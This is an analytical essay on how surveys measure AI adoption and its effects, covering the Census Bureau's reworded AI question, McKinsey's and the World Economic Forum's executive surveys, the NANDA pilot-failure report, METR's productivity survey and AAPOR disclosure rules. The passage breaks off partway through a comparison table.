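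Agreement on presidential approval is partly a result of weighting, though. The September pollster weighted the sample by 2024 vote, and 77 percent of its Republicans but only 4 percent of its Democrats approved of Trump. Once the mix of voters is right, the approval estimate can't be far off. Opinion on AI follows party much less closely. In Annenberg's summer survey, 41 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact, so weighting by vote does little to correct an error in estimates of opinion on AI.

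Volunteer panels also differ in quality. Rivers (2016), in *Pew Research*, discusses an earlier Pew test of nine opt-in samples, under a headline claiming that YouGov consistently beats its competitors on accuracy. Rivers works for YouGov, so he has an interest in that claim, but we can probably learn little about one vendor from another's results. Pew also has an interest, since it owns a probability panel, but in its 2021 test all three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while two of the three opt-in samples came within a point of the actual figure.

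That turnout error is the best available evidence of how a 3 percent cumulative response rate affects a panel. People who join a panel by post seem to be unusually engaged citizens, even after weighting. If Pew's panel has 8 points too many voters, and voters and nonvoters differ by 10 points on some question about AI, the result is off by 0.08 × 10 = 0.8 points, which hardly matters. An error of 4 points would require a difference of 50 points, and few questions about AI divide people that sharply.

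Pew's low cumulative response rate would be much more worrying if people had refused because of the subject. People who threw away the letter were declining to join a general panel, not reacting to AI, and 91 percent of those who did join answered the AI survey. The AI authors had a response rate of 15 percent, five times Pew's cumulative rate. But they decided whether to reply after reading an email about the future of AI, and there are no official benchmarks for checking those who did.

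## The Census question that nearly doubled measured business use of AI

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the main official measure of how many American firms use AI. The Bureau draws respondents from its own register of businesses rather than from a panel vendor. In November 2025 it changed a few words in the survey's AI question, and the measured share of firms using AI rose from about 10 percent to about 17 percent.

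### Who gets the survey

Each year the Bureau picks about 1.2 million businesses and divides them into six panels of about 200,000. It surveys one panel every two weeks, so each business gets the questions every 12 weeks until a new sample replaces it. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the target population is businesses with employees, apart from farms, public bodies and a few other groups. The survey therefore excludes self-employed people who work alone.

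The survey is voluntary. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) gives an average response rate of about 16 percent for the first winter of AI questions. The rate has probably fallen since. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports about 20,000 responses per survey in late 2025, or 10 percent of a panel.

The Bureau weights responses by state, industry and size, but this can't correct for any tendency of AI users to respond more often than similar firms that don't use AI. Few firms are likely to ignore the survey because of AI, though, since most of its 24 questions cover other topics, such as hiring and demand. With 20,000 responses, the national figure has a margin of sampling error of at most 0.7 percentage points before weighting.

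The Bureau began asking about AI in September 2023. It asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks, and gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples. It also asked whether the business would be using AI that way during the next six months. The share of businesses using AI was 3.7 percent in the first survey and 5.4 percent by February 2024.

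Bonney and colleagues chose the narrow wording to track direct and significant use, but they warned that the figures might miss incidental use and AI built into purchased software.

### Why the Bureau changed the wording

Bureau staff later interviewed respondents and found two problems, according to a Bureau document quoted in Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. Some people thought the question did not apply to them because they did not see their business as a producer of goods or services. They misread the question, since businesses such as law firms do produce services. Others answered no but were using AI for hiring, accounting or project management. Their answer may have been correct, because the question left out much of what firms do with AI.

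On November 17, 2025, the Bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions" and kept the same examples. The change came just after a government shutdown had stopped the survey for six weeks, so the last answers to the old question and the first answers to the new one are about two months apart. Measured use rose by about 7 points between them. Some of that could be real growth, but probably not much, because the old figure had grown by 3.9 points in the year to September 2025, or about 0.6 points every two months.

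Results by industry also suggest that the wording caused the increase. In Allen's figures, measured use rose from about 23 to 33 percent in professional services (10.6 points) and more than doubled in manufacturing, from about 5 to 12 percent (7.5 points). A consultancy that writes reports with AI could already say yes to the old question because it was using AI to produce a service, but a factory that used AI only in its sales office could not.

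The Bureau treats the answers to the new question as a separate series because they measure something different. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the payments company Ramp, supported the change but spoke to a Census economist who had opposed it because it ended the record of growth from 2023 to 2025. Kharazian writes that changing a question makes the earlier data essentially "worthless", which goes too far, since the old figures still show that narrow use nearly tripled in two years. But nobody can say how fast AI use for any purpose grew over that period. The Bureau could have linked the two series by giving half of each panel the old question for a few months, and its panels of 200,000 were large enough to split.

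Another wording change has since caused a break in the new series. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, found that from October 19 the Bureau was asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly AI. He also found new examples in the question, such as marketing, customer service and pricing, which might prompt more firms to say yes.

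The name change seems to have had little effect so far. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that reproduces the Bureau's results, gives 24.6 percent for the last survey with the old name. The next two results were 24.2 percent and, for the two weeks ending November 1, 2026, 25.0 percent. The figure had been rising by about half a point per survey, so the first result after the change was roughly a point lower than expected. The figure moved by more than that in February 2026 with no change in wording.

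### Why Europe's figures predicted 34 percent

Before the 2025 change, surveys of American workers found that 35 to 40 percent used AI on the job, while the Census survey found that only 5 to 7 percent of firms used it. The gap puzzled economists. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), by Alexander Bick and four co-authors, attributes it mainly to the Census question and uses European data to estimate how much AI use the question missed.

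Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, coordinates a survey of firms in 32 countries. The survey lists eight AI technologies, such as speech and image recognition, and asks whether the firm uses any of them for any purpose. About 21 percent of EU firms that use AI use it in production, compared with 35 percent for marketing and sales and 31 percent for organizing the business. On average, the share of European firms using AI for any purpose is about five times the share using it in production.

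In early 2025 about 7 percent of US firms used AI in production. Applying the European pattern gives:

predicted use for any purpose = 7 × 5 = 35 percent

The economists calculate 34 percent from the country data, twice what the new Census question found. The gap is wider than that, because the production figure had reached 10 percent by October 2025, which they note would predict about 45 percent.

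Bick and his co-authors considered firm size, since Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but removing those firms from the US figures made little difference. They think question format matters more. The Census Bureau asks one general question with a few examples, and managers may not remember that their phone system uses speech recognition until they see it on a list. The researchers point out that longer sets of questions in two Census supplements produced higher rates.

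The gain in the latest supplement was modest, though. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that between November 2025 and January 2026, 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function and 23 percent had workers who used it for their tasks.

The European multiplier may also be wrong for the United States. Eurostat gives firms a separate box for uses such as marketing, but American firms were asked only about goods and services, and some may have counted a chatbot that answers customers under that question. If so, the 7 percent already included some of the uses that Eurostat counts separately, and multiplying by five counts them again. The Bureau could test both explanations by giving Eurostat's list to part of one panel.

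### Counting firms or counting workers

Even with a perfect question, a survey of firms and a survey of workers would give different figures. Suppose an economy has 100 firms and 2,000 workers:

| Type of firm | Firms | Workers | Firms using AI | Workers at those firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (5 workers each) | 90 | 450 | 18 | 90 |
| Medium (50 workers each) | 9 | 450 | 3 | 150 |
| Large (1,100 workers) | 1 | 1,100 | 1 | 1,100 |
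| All | 100 | 2,000 | 22 | 1,340 |

If every firm counts equally, 22 percent use AI. Weighting firms by employment gives 1,340 / 2,000 = 67 percent, the share of workers whose employer uses AI. If half of those workers use it themselves, a survey of workers would find 34 percent. All three figures are correct, and a headline could call any of them "AI adoption".

The employment-weighted figure also depends heavily on a few answers. If the person replying for the large firm wrongly ticks "no", the share of firms falls from 22 to 21 percent, but the share of workers falls from 67 to 12 percent.

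The real economy is similarly lopsided. Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9 percent of US firms but have 56 percent of the jobs, and they use AI the most. Allen compares three surveys from late 2025. The Census survey found that 18 percent of firms used AI, and a survey of individuals found that 41 percent of the workforce used generative AI at work. The Atlanta Fed's survey of executives found that 78 percent of the labor force worked at firms that used AI (coincidentally the same number as the consultancy McKinsey's figure for organizations).

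Allen thinks the main reason for the spread is that the surveys count different things and have different mixes of firm sizes. The Census Bureau's own data suggest that these differences explain less than half of the gap between 18 and 78 percent. When the Bureau weighted its 18 percent by employment, the figure rose to 32 percent.

Another part of the gap comes from respondents who don't know whether their firm uses AI. The Bureau keeps them in the total, which lowers the rate, and they tend to work at larger firms. In the first winter of the survey, firms whose respondents didn't know about either current or future use had 19 percent of all employment. If that share is still about a fifth, leaving those firms out would raise the rate from 32 percent to 40, with another 38 points left to explain.

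Executives may know more about their firm's AI use than the person who receives the Bureau's email, who might work in accounting. They may also feel pressure to say that their firm uses AI, as Allen suggests, or they may count very light use. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. The executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years.

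According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 41 percent of employees work at firms where workers use AI for their tasks. The share of workers who use AI should be well below that, because not everyone at such a firm will use it, but the survey of individuals also found 41 percent. The two surveys cover slightly different groups, but either firms still miss some of their staff's AI use or workers overstate it. Bick and his co-authors call the old gap between worker and firm surveys mostly illusory. The new question has certainly shrunk that gap but hasn't closed it.

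### What Ramp's customers pay for

Ramp, which sells corporate cards and software for paying bills, has an AI index that measures the share of its customers that pay for AI products, without relying on survey answers. For December 2025 the index was 46.6 percent, compared with about 18 percent in the Census survey.

The index covers Ramp's customers, though, who chose a service of this kind and are probably younger and more comfortable with software than the typical American business, which has fewer than five employees. Firm age matters because Bonney and colleagues found in 2023–24 that 7.1 percent of the youngest firms used AI, compared with 2.8 percent of the oldest.

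Summaries can easily omit this limit. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed's data service, reports that "more than half of all businesses" were paying for AI by September 2026, but the data series it uses is titled "Artificial Intelligence Adoption by Ramp Businesses".

The index also misses some AI use among Ramp's customers, because it can't detect free tools or AI features inside other software. Nobody knows whether that undercount is bigger than the overcount from Ramp's unusual customers, so the figure for all US businesses could be well above or below Ramp's.

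Ramp's data are more useful for checking changes. If real AI use had nearly doubled in the autumn of 2025, spending on it should have jumped too. But Ramp's index rose by only 1.6 points in December, its largest monthly rise since April, which supports the view that the jump in the Census figure came from the new question.

### Slow adoption or a narrow question

For two years, many readers took the low Census figure as a measure of all business use. Bick and his co-authors report that several early papers treated it as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms, then asked why workers had adopted it faster and what that meant for productivity. Bonney and colleagues had carefully described the limits of their question, but still concluded that generative AI had "not yet led to an explosion of AI use among businesses". In 2025, *The Emerging AI 'Révolution Tranquille' in America* used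 the same data to conclude that adoption was low but increasing. Both conclusions are fair for AI used to produce goods and services, but the data did not safely support either one for business use in general.

Kharazian made a different mistake in calling the official rate "stuck between 3% and 9%", because a rate that rises from 3 to 9 percent has tripled.

The most dramatic misreading concerned large firms. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data in which AI use among firms with at least 250 employees fell from about 14 to 12 percent over the summer. ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* reported the fall as a sign of hesitation and quoted a finance professor who thought the chart meant that "trillions in AI cap ex should probably be reconsidered".

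The fall was weak evidence that large firms were using AI less, even in production. Large firms make up about 2 percent of the responses, about 440 firms per survey, so the margin of error on one reading is about 3 points. Averaging six surveys, as Willison does in his version of the chart, reduces it to about 1.2 points, but chance could still explain much of a two-point fall. The Bureau had also replaced its entire sample in mid-July 2025, so the later averages included different firms from the earlier ones. Under the broader question, use among large firms was around 30 percent by February 2026 and 41 percent by October.

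### How well firms predicted their own use

The question about the next six months lets us compare firms' plans with what firms later reported. The late 2025 plans and their outcome come from TechInformed, and the spring 2026 figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. The other figures below come from Bonney and colleagues, Allen, the St. Louis Fed and Kent Applied.

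| When firms were asked | Using AI then | Expected to use it within six months | Using it about six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.7% | 6.3% | 5.4% |
| February 2024 | 5.4% | 6.6% | about 5.7% |
| Early 2025 | about 7% | about 9% | about 9% |
| Late 2025 | 17–18% | over 20% | just over 21% |
| Spring 2026 | 19.8% | at most 23% | 25.0% |

The 5.7 percent for September 2024 comes from Allen's figures for the next year, when use grew by 3.9 points, or 68 percent (3.9 / 0.68 = 5.7). The outcome in the last row is a little less certain because that row spans the change to "Super Intelligence".

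Firms overestimated their future AI use at first and slightly underestimated it more recently. Their plans were still more accurate than assuming no change in every row except February 2024, when the plans missed by 0.9 points and assuming no change would have missed by 0.3.

*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper by Highfill and Samuels, found the same pattern, with adoption first slower than expected, then briefly faster, and recently close to plan. According to the BEA's *Research Spotlight*, firms' plans came within 2 percentage points of later use on average, with large differences between industries. An error of that size matters more when one in twenty firms uses AI than when a quarter do.

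Businesses' plans also signaled that growth in AI use would speed up. The Economic Innovation Group, a research organization, noticed that expected use began to climb in August 2024, about six months before current use began to rise faster.

This record has two limits. First, it compares totals, so firms that took up AI without planning to may have offset others that dropped their plans. Many firms could have changed course, since about 15 percent of those using AI in the first winter expected to stop within six months. Second, the plans predict later answers to the same question. In early 2025 firms accurately forecast the share that would use AI in producing goods or services, but that forecast left out most of what European firms use AI for.

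Predicting the benefits of AI is harder than predicting whether a firm will use it. Highfill and Samuels also found that the reasons firms gave for adopting AI did not consistently match later results in their industries. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. Firms' good record on six-month plans is little reason to trust either forecast.

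## What consultancies report from executives and employees

Months before the Census Bureau changed its question, journalists, officials and think tanks were citing a much higher figure for business use of AI. That figure, 78 percent, comes from the consultancy McKinsey, which asks people about the organizations they work for.

### From 78 percent of respondents to 78 percent of organizations

In March 2025, McKinsey's *The state of AI* reported that 78 percent of respondents worked for organizations that used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or IT. Within the month, AIwire's trade article *McKinsey Highlights How Organizations are Rewiring for AI Success* (2025) described this as 78 percent of organizations rather than respondents.

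By September the figure was on the Census Bureau's website, where *Census Bureau's 2023 Annual Business Survey Provides Insight into Technology Adoption* mentions that about 78 percent of organizations reported using AI in 2024. It credits Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics, and doesn't name McKinsey. At the time, the Bureau's own survey, which used the old, narrow question, found that about 10 percent of American firms used AI.

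A month later the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wrote to the Bureau about another of the Bureau's surveys. Its *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2025) gives the figure as "78% of workers surveyed" who said that their employers use AI. This is closer to what McKinsey asked, but "workers" suggests a cross-section of staff. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 1,490 participants answered a question about their own use of AI at work. Of these, 654 were top executives, such as chief executives, and another 424 were executives or senior managers, together making up 72 percent.

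If the 78 percent is a share of people rather than organizations, a large bank with ten respondents counts ten times. McKinsey doesn't state whether it accepts more than one reply per organization.

### What McKinsey discloses about its sample

The 78 percent comes from an online survey of 1,491 people in 101 countries in the second half of July 2024. According to McKinsey, they represented "the full range" of regions, industries and company sizes, which means every kind of company was included, but not necessarily in its true proportion. Forty-two percent of participants worked for organizations with more than $500 million in annual revenue, though very few of the world's businesses are that large.

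McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of global GDP, which corrects the mix of countries but not of company sizes. The weighting seems to make little difference. In 2026, 1,521 of 1,719 participants (88.5 percent) worked for organizations that used AI, and the published weighted figure was 89 percent.

McKinsey doesn't say how it found its respondents, how many people it invited or how it confirmed their jobs, although fake respondents are a known problem in business surveys. It says the weights correct for "differences in response rates", so it presumably knows the rates, but it doesn't publish them. About a third of the 2026 sample (552 people) had also completed the 2025 survey, so McKinsey probably uses the same list each year. If that list is mostly clients and readers of its research, respondents may well work for organizations that adopt new technology early.

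A higher response rate among AI users would also raise the figure, and we can work out by how much. For every 22 respondents whose organization did not use AI, 78 worked for one that did. If people in the second group were twice as likely to reply, the real share among those invited was:

(78 / 2) / (78 / 2 + 22) = 64 percent

If organizations that use AI were three times as likely to respond as those that don't, the true share using AI was 54 percent. They would have to be about 16 times as likely to respond to bring the figure down to the 18 percent that the Census Bureau found for American firms in late 2025. Nonresponse therefore probably explains only a small part of that gap. The size of the organizations and the difference between asking people and counting firms are more likely causes.

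McKinsey plots its AI use figures as a single trend line, although the definition of use has changed three times, which it explains in a footnote. In 2017, "AI use" meant using AI in a core part of the business or at scale, and 20 percent of respondents reported it. In 2018, it meant building at least one AI capability into a process or product, and 47 percent did. The definition became having adopted AI in at least one function in 2020, and regular use in at least one function in 2025. Much of the jump from 20 to 47 percent probably came from the looser definition, as the Census Bureau's jump did in 2025.

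### The 6 percent that McKinsey calls high performers

The newest edition, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that almost every respondent's organization uses AI but few make much money from it. Thirty-seven percent of respondents see any positive effect on their organization's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes, a measure of profit). "High performers", defined as respondents who attribute at least 5 percent of EBIT to AI and describe its value as "significant", make up 6 percent (92 respondents), the same share as in 2025.

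A company with a profit of $1 billion would have to attribute $50 million of it to AI to qualify. Few companies can measure AI's contribution that precisely, and nobody outside the companies checked the answers. The second condition depends on the respondent's opinion.

This weakens the comparison behind McKinsey's advice. Nearly three quarters of high performers had fundamentally redesigned some of their work around AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents. High performers were also twice as likely to say that their leaders were committed to AI. Someone who is enthusiastic about AI is more likely both to call its value significant and to describe the company's leaders as committed, and this alone would produce a gap, though the practices may still raise profits. McKinsey sells advice on how to transform a business with AI, and Tinkoff and Van der Veken both lead its AI arm. A stronger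 test would record companies' practices first and then follow their published accounts for several years.

### Executives who expect to cut staff

Surveys of executives are also a common source of forecasts about jobs. In the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025*, 41 percent of employers expected to reduce their workforce by 2030 as AI becomes able to do more of their employees' work.

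The World Economic Forum aimed its survey at chief executives and heads of personnel, training and strategy, who should know their companies' plans. It received 1,043 responses between May and September 2024 from companies with 14.1 million employees, an average of about 13,500 each. It asked its partners, including business schools, employers' associations and research institutes, to approach the largest companies in their economies, with a minimum of 500 employees. The survey excluded small firms and informal work. The Forum gives no response rate and may not know how many companies received the survey, since partners passed it on through their own networks.

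These executives can represent large employers with links to such networks. KSL's headline, *41% of companies worldwide plan to reduce workforces by 2030*, applied the figure to companies in general, though the article's text mentioned "hundreds of large companies". Most of the world's companies have far fewer than 500 employees.

The report also contains a second 41 percent figure, the share of employers who foresee staff reductions because workers' skills are becoming obsolete. That question covered every trend affecting business, from technology to the economy. eWeek (2025) merged the two figures, reporting that 41 percent expected cuts due to AI, "citing skills obsolescence" as the reason.

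Neither figure measures how many jobs will be lost. A company that plans to cut 50 posts out of 10,000 counts as much as one that plans to cut half its staff. Since 41 percent of employers planned cuts and 69 percent planned to recruit people who can design or improve AI tools, at least 10 percent must have planned both (69 + 41 − 100). Some of these will probably end up with as many employees as before.

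The 2030 deadline is too far off to check directly, but McKinsey has asked a similar question about the next year. The first two rows below compare what respondents expected in mid-2025 with what respondents reported in mid-2026. A change counted only if it reached 3 percent of the workforce, and the remaining respondents didn't know.

| Effect of AI on the number of employees | Decrease | Little or no change | Increase |
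|---|---|---|---|
| Expected in 2025 for the next year | 32% | 43% | 13% |
| Reported in 2026 for the past year | 14% | 66% | 8% |
| Expected in 2026 for the next year | 39% | 43% | 10% |

Fewer than half as many respondents reported cuts as had expected them. Increases were also less common than expected, so respondents seem to have overestimated change in both directions. Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered in both years, so a change in the sample is unlikely to explain it. Some planned cuts may have come after the second survey, which took place only about ten months after the first. In the Census Bureau's survey, firms predicted their own use of AI much more accurately, perhaps because buying software is quicker and easier than dismissing people.

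Shrinking the World Economic Forum's 41 percent by the same proportion, to about 18 percent, would be a mistake, because its respondents have until 2030 to carry out their staffing plans and know more about such plans than McKinsey's respondents, who include junior staff. But a plan to cut staff because of AI is clearly weaker evidence than a report of having done so.

The U.S. Census Bureau found that businesses that adopted AI between 2020 and 2022 most often reported no change in their number of workers. When AI did have an effect, increases were more common than decreases. Almost all of that period came before ChatGPT, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of today's systems.

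A newer World Economic Forum figure, reported in New Kerala's *AI could reshape jobs globally by 2030, asserts WEF white paper* (2026), is that about 54 percent of executives expect AI to displace existing jobs. An executive can expect this without planning any cuts, so the figure doesn't show a rise from the earlier 41 percent, which measured planned cuts.

### "95 percent of AI pilots fail"

In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that nearly all companies' trials of generative AI were stalling, with only about 5 percent quickly raising revenue. Three days later, Fortune published *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025). The source was *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from NANDA, a project that grew out of the MIT Media Lab and builds infrastructure for AI agents to work together.

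The evidence consisted of interviews with representatives of 52 organizations, questionnaires from 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. Fortune gave the numbers as 150 interviews and 350 employees. The 95 percent comes from a chart of how far organizations had got with two kinds of tool:

| Kind of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
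|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Built for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

Subtracting the 5 percent in the last row from 100 gives 95. But as the podcast host Rob Wiblin points out in a critique of the report, Wiblin (2026), 80 percent of the organizations never piloted a task-specific tool, so they had nothing that could fail. Among those that did, the success rate was:

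5 / 20 = 25 percent

For general-purpose tools it was 40 / 50 = 80 percent.

If the chart's percentages refer to the 52 organizations interviewed, as Wiblin infers, only about ten piloted a task-specific tool and two or three succeeded. The 52 weren't a random sample, and Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that organizations willing to discuss their problems with AI may differ from others. Even in a random sample, three successes among 52 organizations would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 1 to 16 percent, and three successes in ten pilots with a success rate from 7 to 65 percent.

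The chart also counts organizations rather than pilots, so a company that ran ten pilots and kept one would appear as a success. The interviewers asked how many pilots each organization had launched since January 2024 and how many it had deployed at scale. Those answers could have produced a failure rate for pilots, but the report doesn't give one.

Challapally and colleagues also describe success in several ways:

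- The summary claims that 95 percent of organizations get "zero return".
- A note under the chart counts a task-specific tool as a success if users or executives remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit.
- The appendix defines success as deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable targets, and states that returns were measured six months after the pilot.

A tool that pays for itself but has no marked effect would fail the second test, although its return is not zero. Kevin Werbach, a professor of law and business, made this objection and called on NANDA to release its data or retract the report. Raynovich (2025) quotes the objection at length in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*.

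Another result conflicts with the 5 percent figure. Challapally and colleagues report that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67 percent of the time, and tools built in-house about 33 percent. If these are success rates, the overall rate must lie between them, well above even the 25 percent in the chart. A table elsewhere in the report labels almost the same numbers as shares of all deployments, which would fit their total of about 100, but in that case they don't show that buying works twice as often as building.

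The report's four authors have an interest in its advice to buy. They conclude that AI tools fail because they don't remember or learn, and that agents can solve this. They name NANDA among the frameworks that will help. According to Wiblin, all four work on agent technology, one of them at Microsoft and one at a startup. The report says it does not reflect their employers' views, but it does not present their work on agents as a conflict of interest.

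Some of the criticism also goes too far. Wiblin suggests the headline should have been that a quarter of custom AI applications "rapidly turn a profit", but the chart counts organizations, not applications, and a remark about higher productivity is enough for one to qualify. Raynovich cites more than 130 case studies of companies that gained from AI, though he admits that his firm was looking for successes.

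The evidence still supports a modest finding that, in a small group of organizations in early 2025, general tools such as ChatGPT spread much further than tools for specific tasks. This is plausible, since a chatbot is cheap and easy to try.

Two months after the NANDA story, as Romero (2025), in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies*, recounts, a report from the Wharton business school found that 75 percent of enterprises already saw a positive return on generative AI. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because the researchers set the bar at very different heights:

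| Source | What counts as success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Challapally and colleagues, 2025 | Marked, sustained effect from a task-specific tool | 5% of organizations |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, 2026 | At least 5 percent of profit, and "significant" value | 6% of respondents |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, 2026 | Any positive effect on profit | 37% of respondents |
| Wharton, 2025 | Positive return on generative AI | 75% of enterprises |
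| Tinkoff and colleagues, 2026 | Better personal productivity | 80% of respondents who use AI at work |

Three of the five rows come from the same McKinsey survey, and people can cite numbers from it to argue either that AI is failing or that it is succeeding.

### What counts as an agent

The word "agent" causes similar trouble. For McKinsey, Tinkoff and colleagues define agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a task on their own. For NANDA, Challapally and colleagues define agentic AI as also having lasting memory and learning from its interactions. A coding tool that plans and makes a ten-step change but remembers nothing from earlier sessions is therefore an agent under McKinsey's definition but not under NANDA's.

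Challapally and colleagues don't give an adoption rate for agents, but they described "early enterprise experiments" in mid-2025. McKinsey's survey that summer found that 62 percent of respondents worked for organizations at least experimenting with agents (Mitchell, 2025, *McKinsey report shows AI interest but slow scaling*). Both descriptions could be true, because experimenting is a low bar. NANDA's stricter definition would almost certainly have produced a lower rate in the same organizations.

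The meaning of "use" matters at least as much. In the same article, the share whose organizations were scaling agents, meaning that they had moved beyond trials, was 23 percent. For 2026, McKinsey gives separate results for 595 respondents at organizations with at least $1 billion in revenue and 1,035 at smaller ones. Combining them gives the overall rates in the first two rows:

scaling in at least one function = (595 × 40 + 1,035 × 22) / 1,630 = 29 percent

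| What respondents reported about agents in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| At least experimenting | about 64% |
| Scaling in at least one function | about 29% |
| Scaling across the organization | about 20% |
| Scaling in the IT function, the most common place | 12% |

McKinsey's summary opens with a fifth figure, that 40 percent of large organizations were scaling agents. All five figures use the same definition of an agent. Only a split-sample test of McKinsey's wording against NANDA's would show how much the definition affects the results.

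### Faster work and more valuable work

METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. They included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. METR asked how much AI had changed the speed of their work and, separately, its value, meaning how valuable they, their team or their managers would find it.

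The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but the three questions about value gave medians of only 1.4 to 2 times. A researcher who uses AI to build a website illustrates why the two can differ. Suppose that the website takes a tenth of the working week and would have taken 30 times as long by hand, while the other nine tenths go at the normal pace:

speed = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times

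If the website is barely useful, the researcher's work is hardly more valuable than before. METR thinks people often answer questions about productivity in terms of speed, and that this overstates the gain.

One of the value questions also asked about other years. The median was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. All three figures come from the same survey in early 2026, so the apparent rise relies on respondents' memory of 2025 and their forecasts for 2027.

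METR gave several reasons to doubt the answers. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied. It found others through social media and its staff's contacts, and the people who finished a long survey may have thought about AI more than most. METR's own employees, who know about earlier research on how people misjudge how much AI helps them, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of at least 10 times on two or more questions about value. It could see public results of the work in two of those cases, and concluded that both people had overstated the gain.

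The strongest reason to doubt self-reported gains comes from an early 2025 experiment in which METR compared 16 developers' beliefs with their measured working times. The developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points on average. METR notes that the remembered gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 is broadly consistent with what those developers believed. Their beliefs were wrong, so the agreement gives little reason to trust the remembered figure.

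Consistency within the survey has the same limit, because people can be consistently wrong. METR removed only 10 of 359 responses for contradictory or careless answers. It also found that answers to two of the value questions differed noticeably when they should have been equivalent. The median participant said they would give up 29 percent of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, which would fit a large gain. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it estimated the salaries with an AI model and because employers receive most of the benefit.

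METR recommends that AI companies put such questions to managers or productivity researchers instead of the workers themselves. It also wants to survey the same people again, which would show whether they report a gain of 2.5 times in March 2027, though this would still compare one opinion with another.

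## What the surveys disclose, and how much to discount

METR published enough about its survey of technical workers for readers to see its weak points, including a response rate of about 2 percent. McKinsey has published much less about the survey behind its 78 percent figure, so readers have little basis for deciding how far to trust it. Both surveys can fairly be judged against the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) code, which covers what researchers should disclose.

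### What a pollster should publish

AAPOR revised its code in June 2026. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) lists twelve things that researchers should publish along with their results:

1. The method of collecting data, such as a survey, a focus group or interviews run by AI.
2. The sponsor, the original funder if that is someone else, and whoever did the research.
3. The exact questions and answer options, plus anything earlier in the questionnaire that might have influenced the answers.
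4. The population, with the rules that define it.
5. The source of the sample, including whether it was random, volunteer or AI-generated, the frame, the supplier's name and any payment.
6. The means of contact and interview, and the languages offered.
7. The dates.
8. The number of completed interviews, and how precise the results are.
9. The weighting, with the variables and where the population figures came from.
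10. The checks on data quality, such as attention checks and screening for bots.
11. A general statement of the study's limitations.
12. Any use of AI to collect or process data, and how people checked its work.

The last item is new since the 2021 version.

AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards* adds seven items that researchers must provide within 30 days of a request. One is a record of what happened to everyone in the sample, which outsiders need to calculate a response rate. A pollster can therefore follow the code on release day without revealing how many people ignored the survey. This is a weakness for surveys of AI experts, where most of the doubt comes from the people who didn't reply. AAPOR also expects researchers to share anonymised data, but lets them withhold it for up to a year.

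A client, such as a campaign group, that publishes a poll's results takes on the duty to disclose. Pollsters may keep some questions private, but not ones that could have affected the published answers, such as the twelve items that TechNet placed between its two identical questions about state AI laws.

### Eight surveys against the code

The table covers one survey from each case. AAPOR expects surveyors to disclose six of the nine items when they release results. They need to disclose the number of people invited and the response rate only on request, and they can take up to a year to release the data. "Part" means the description is too loose for another team to repeat the step. The last column shows how much of the results outsiders can see.

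| Survey | Sponsor | Population | Frame | Vendor | Invited | Response rate | Weighting | Full questions | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors, 2023 (AI Impacts) | Yes | Yes | Yes | None used | 18,459 | 15% | Equal weights | Yes | Raw answers |
| AI experts, 2024 (Pew) | Yes | Yes | Yes | SSRS (fieldwork) | 7,933 | 12% | Unweighted | Yes | Tables |
| Expert panel, 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Yes | Part | Part | None used | About 4,000 | 7% | As a check only | Yes | Tables |
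| US adults, 2024 (Pew) | Yes | Yes | Yes | SSRS (fieldwork) | 5,961 | 91%, or 3% cumulative | Yes | Yes | Raw answers |
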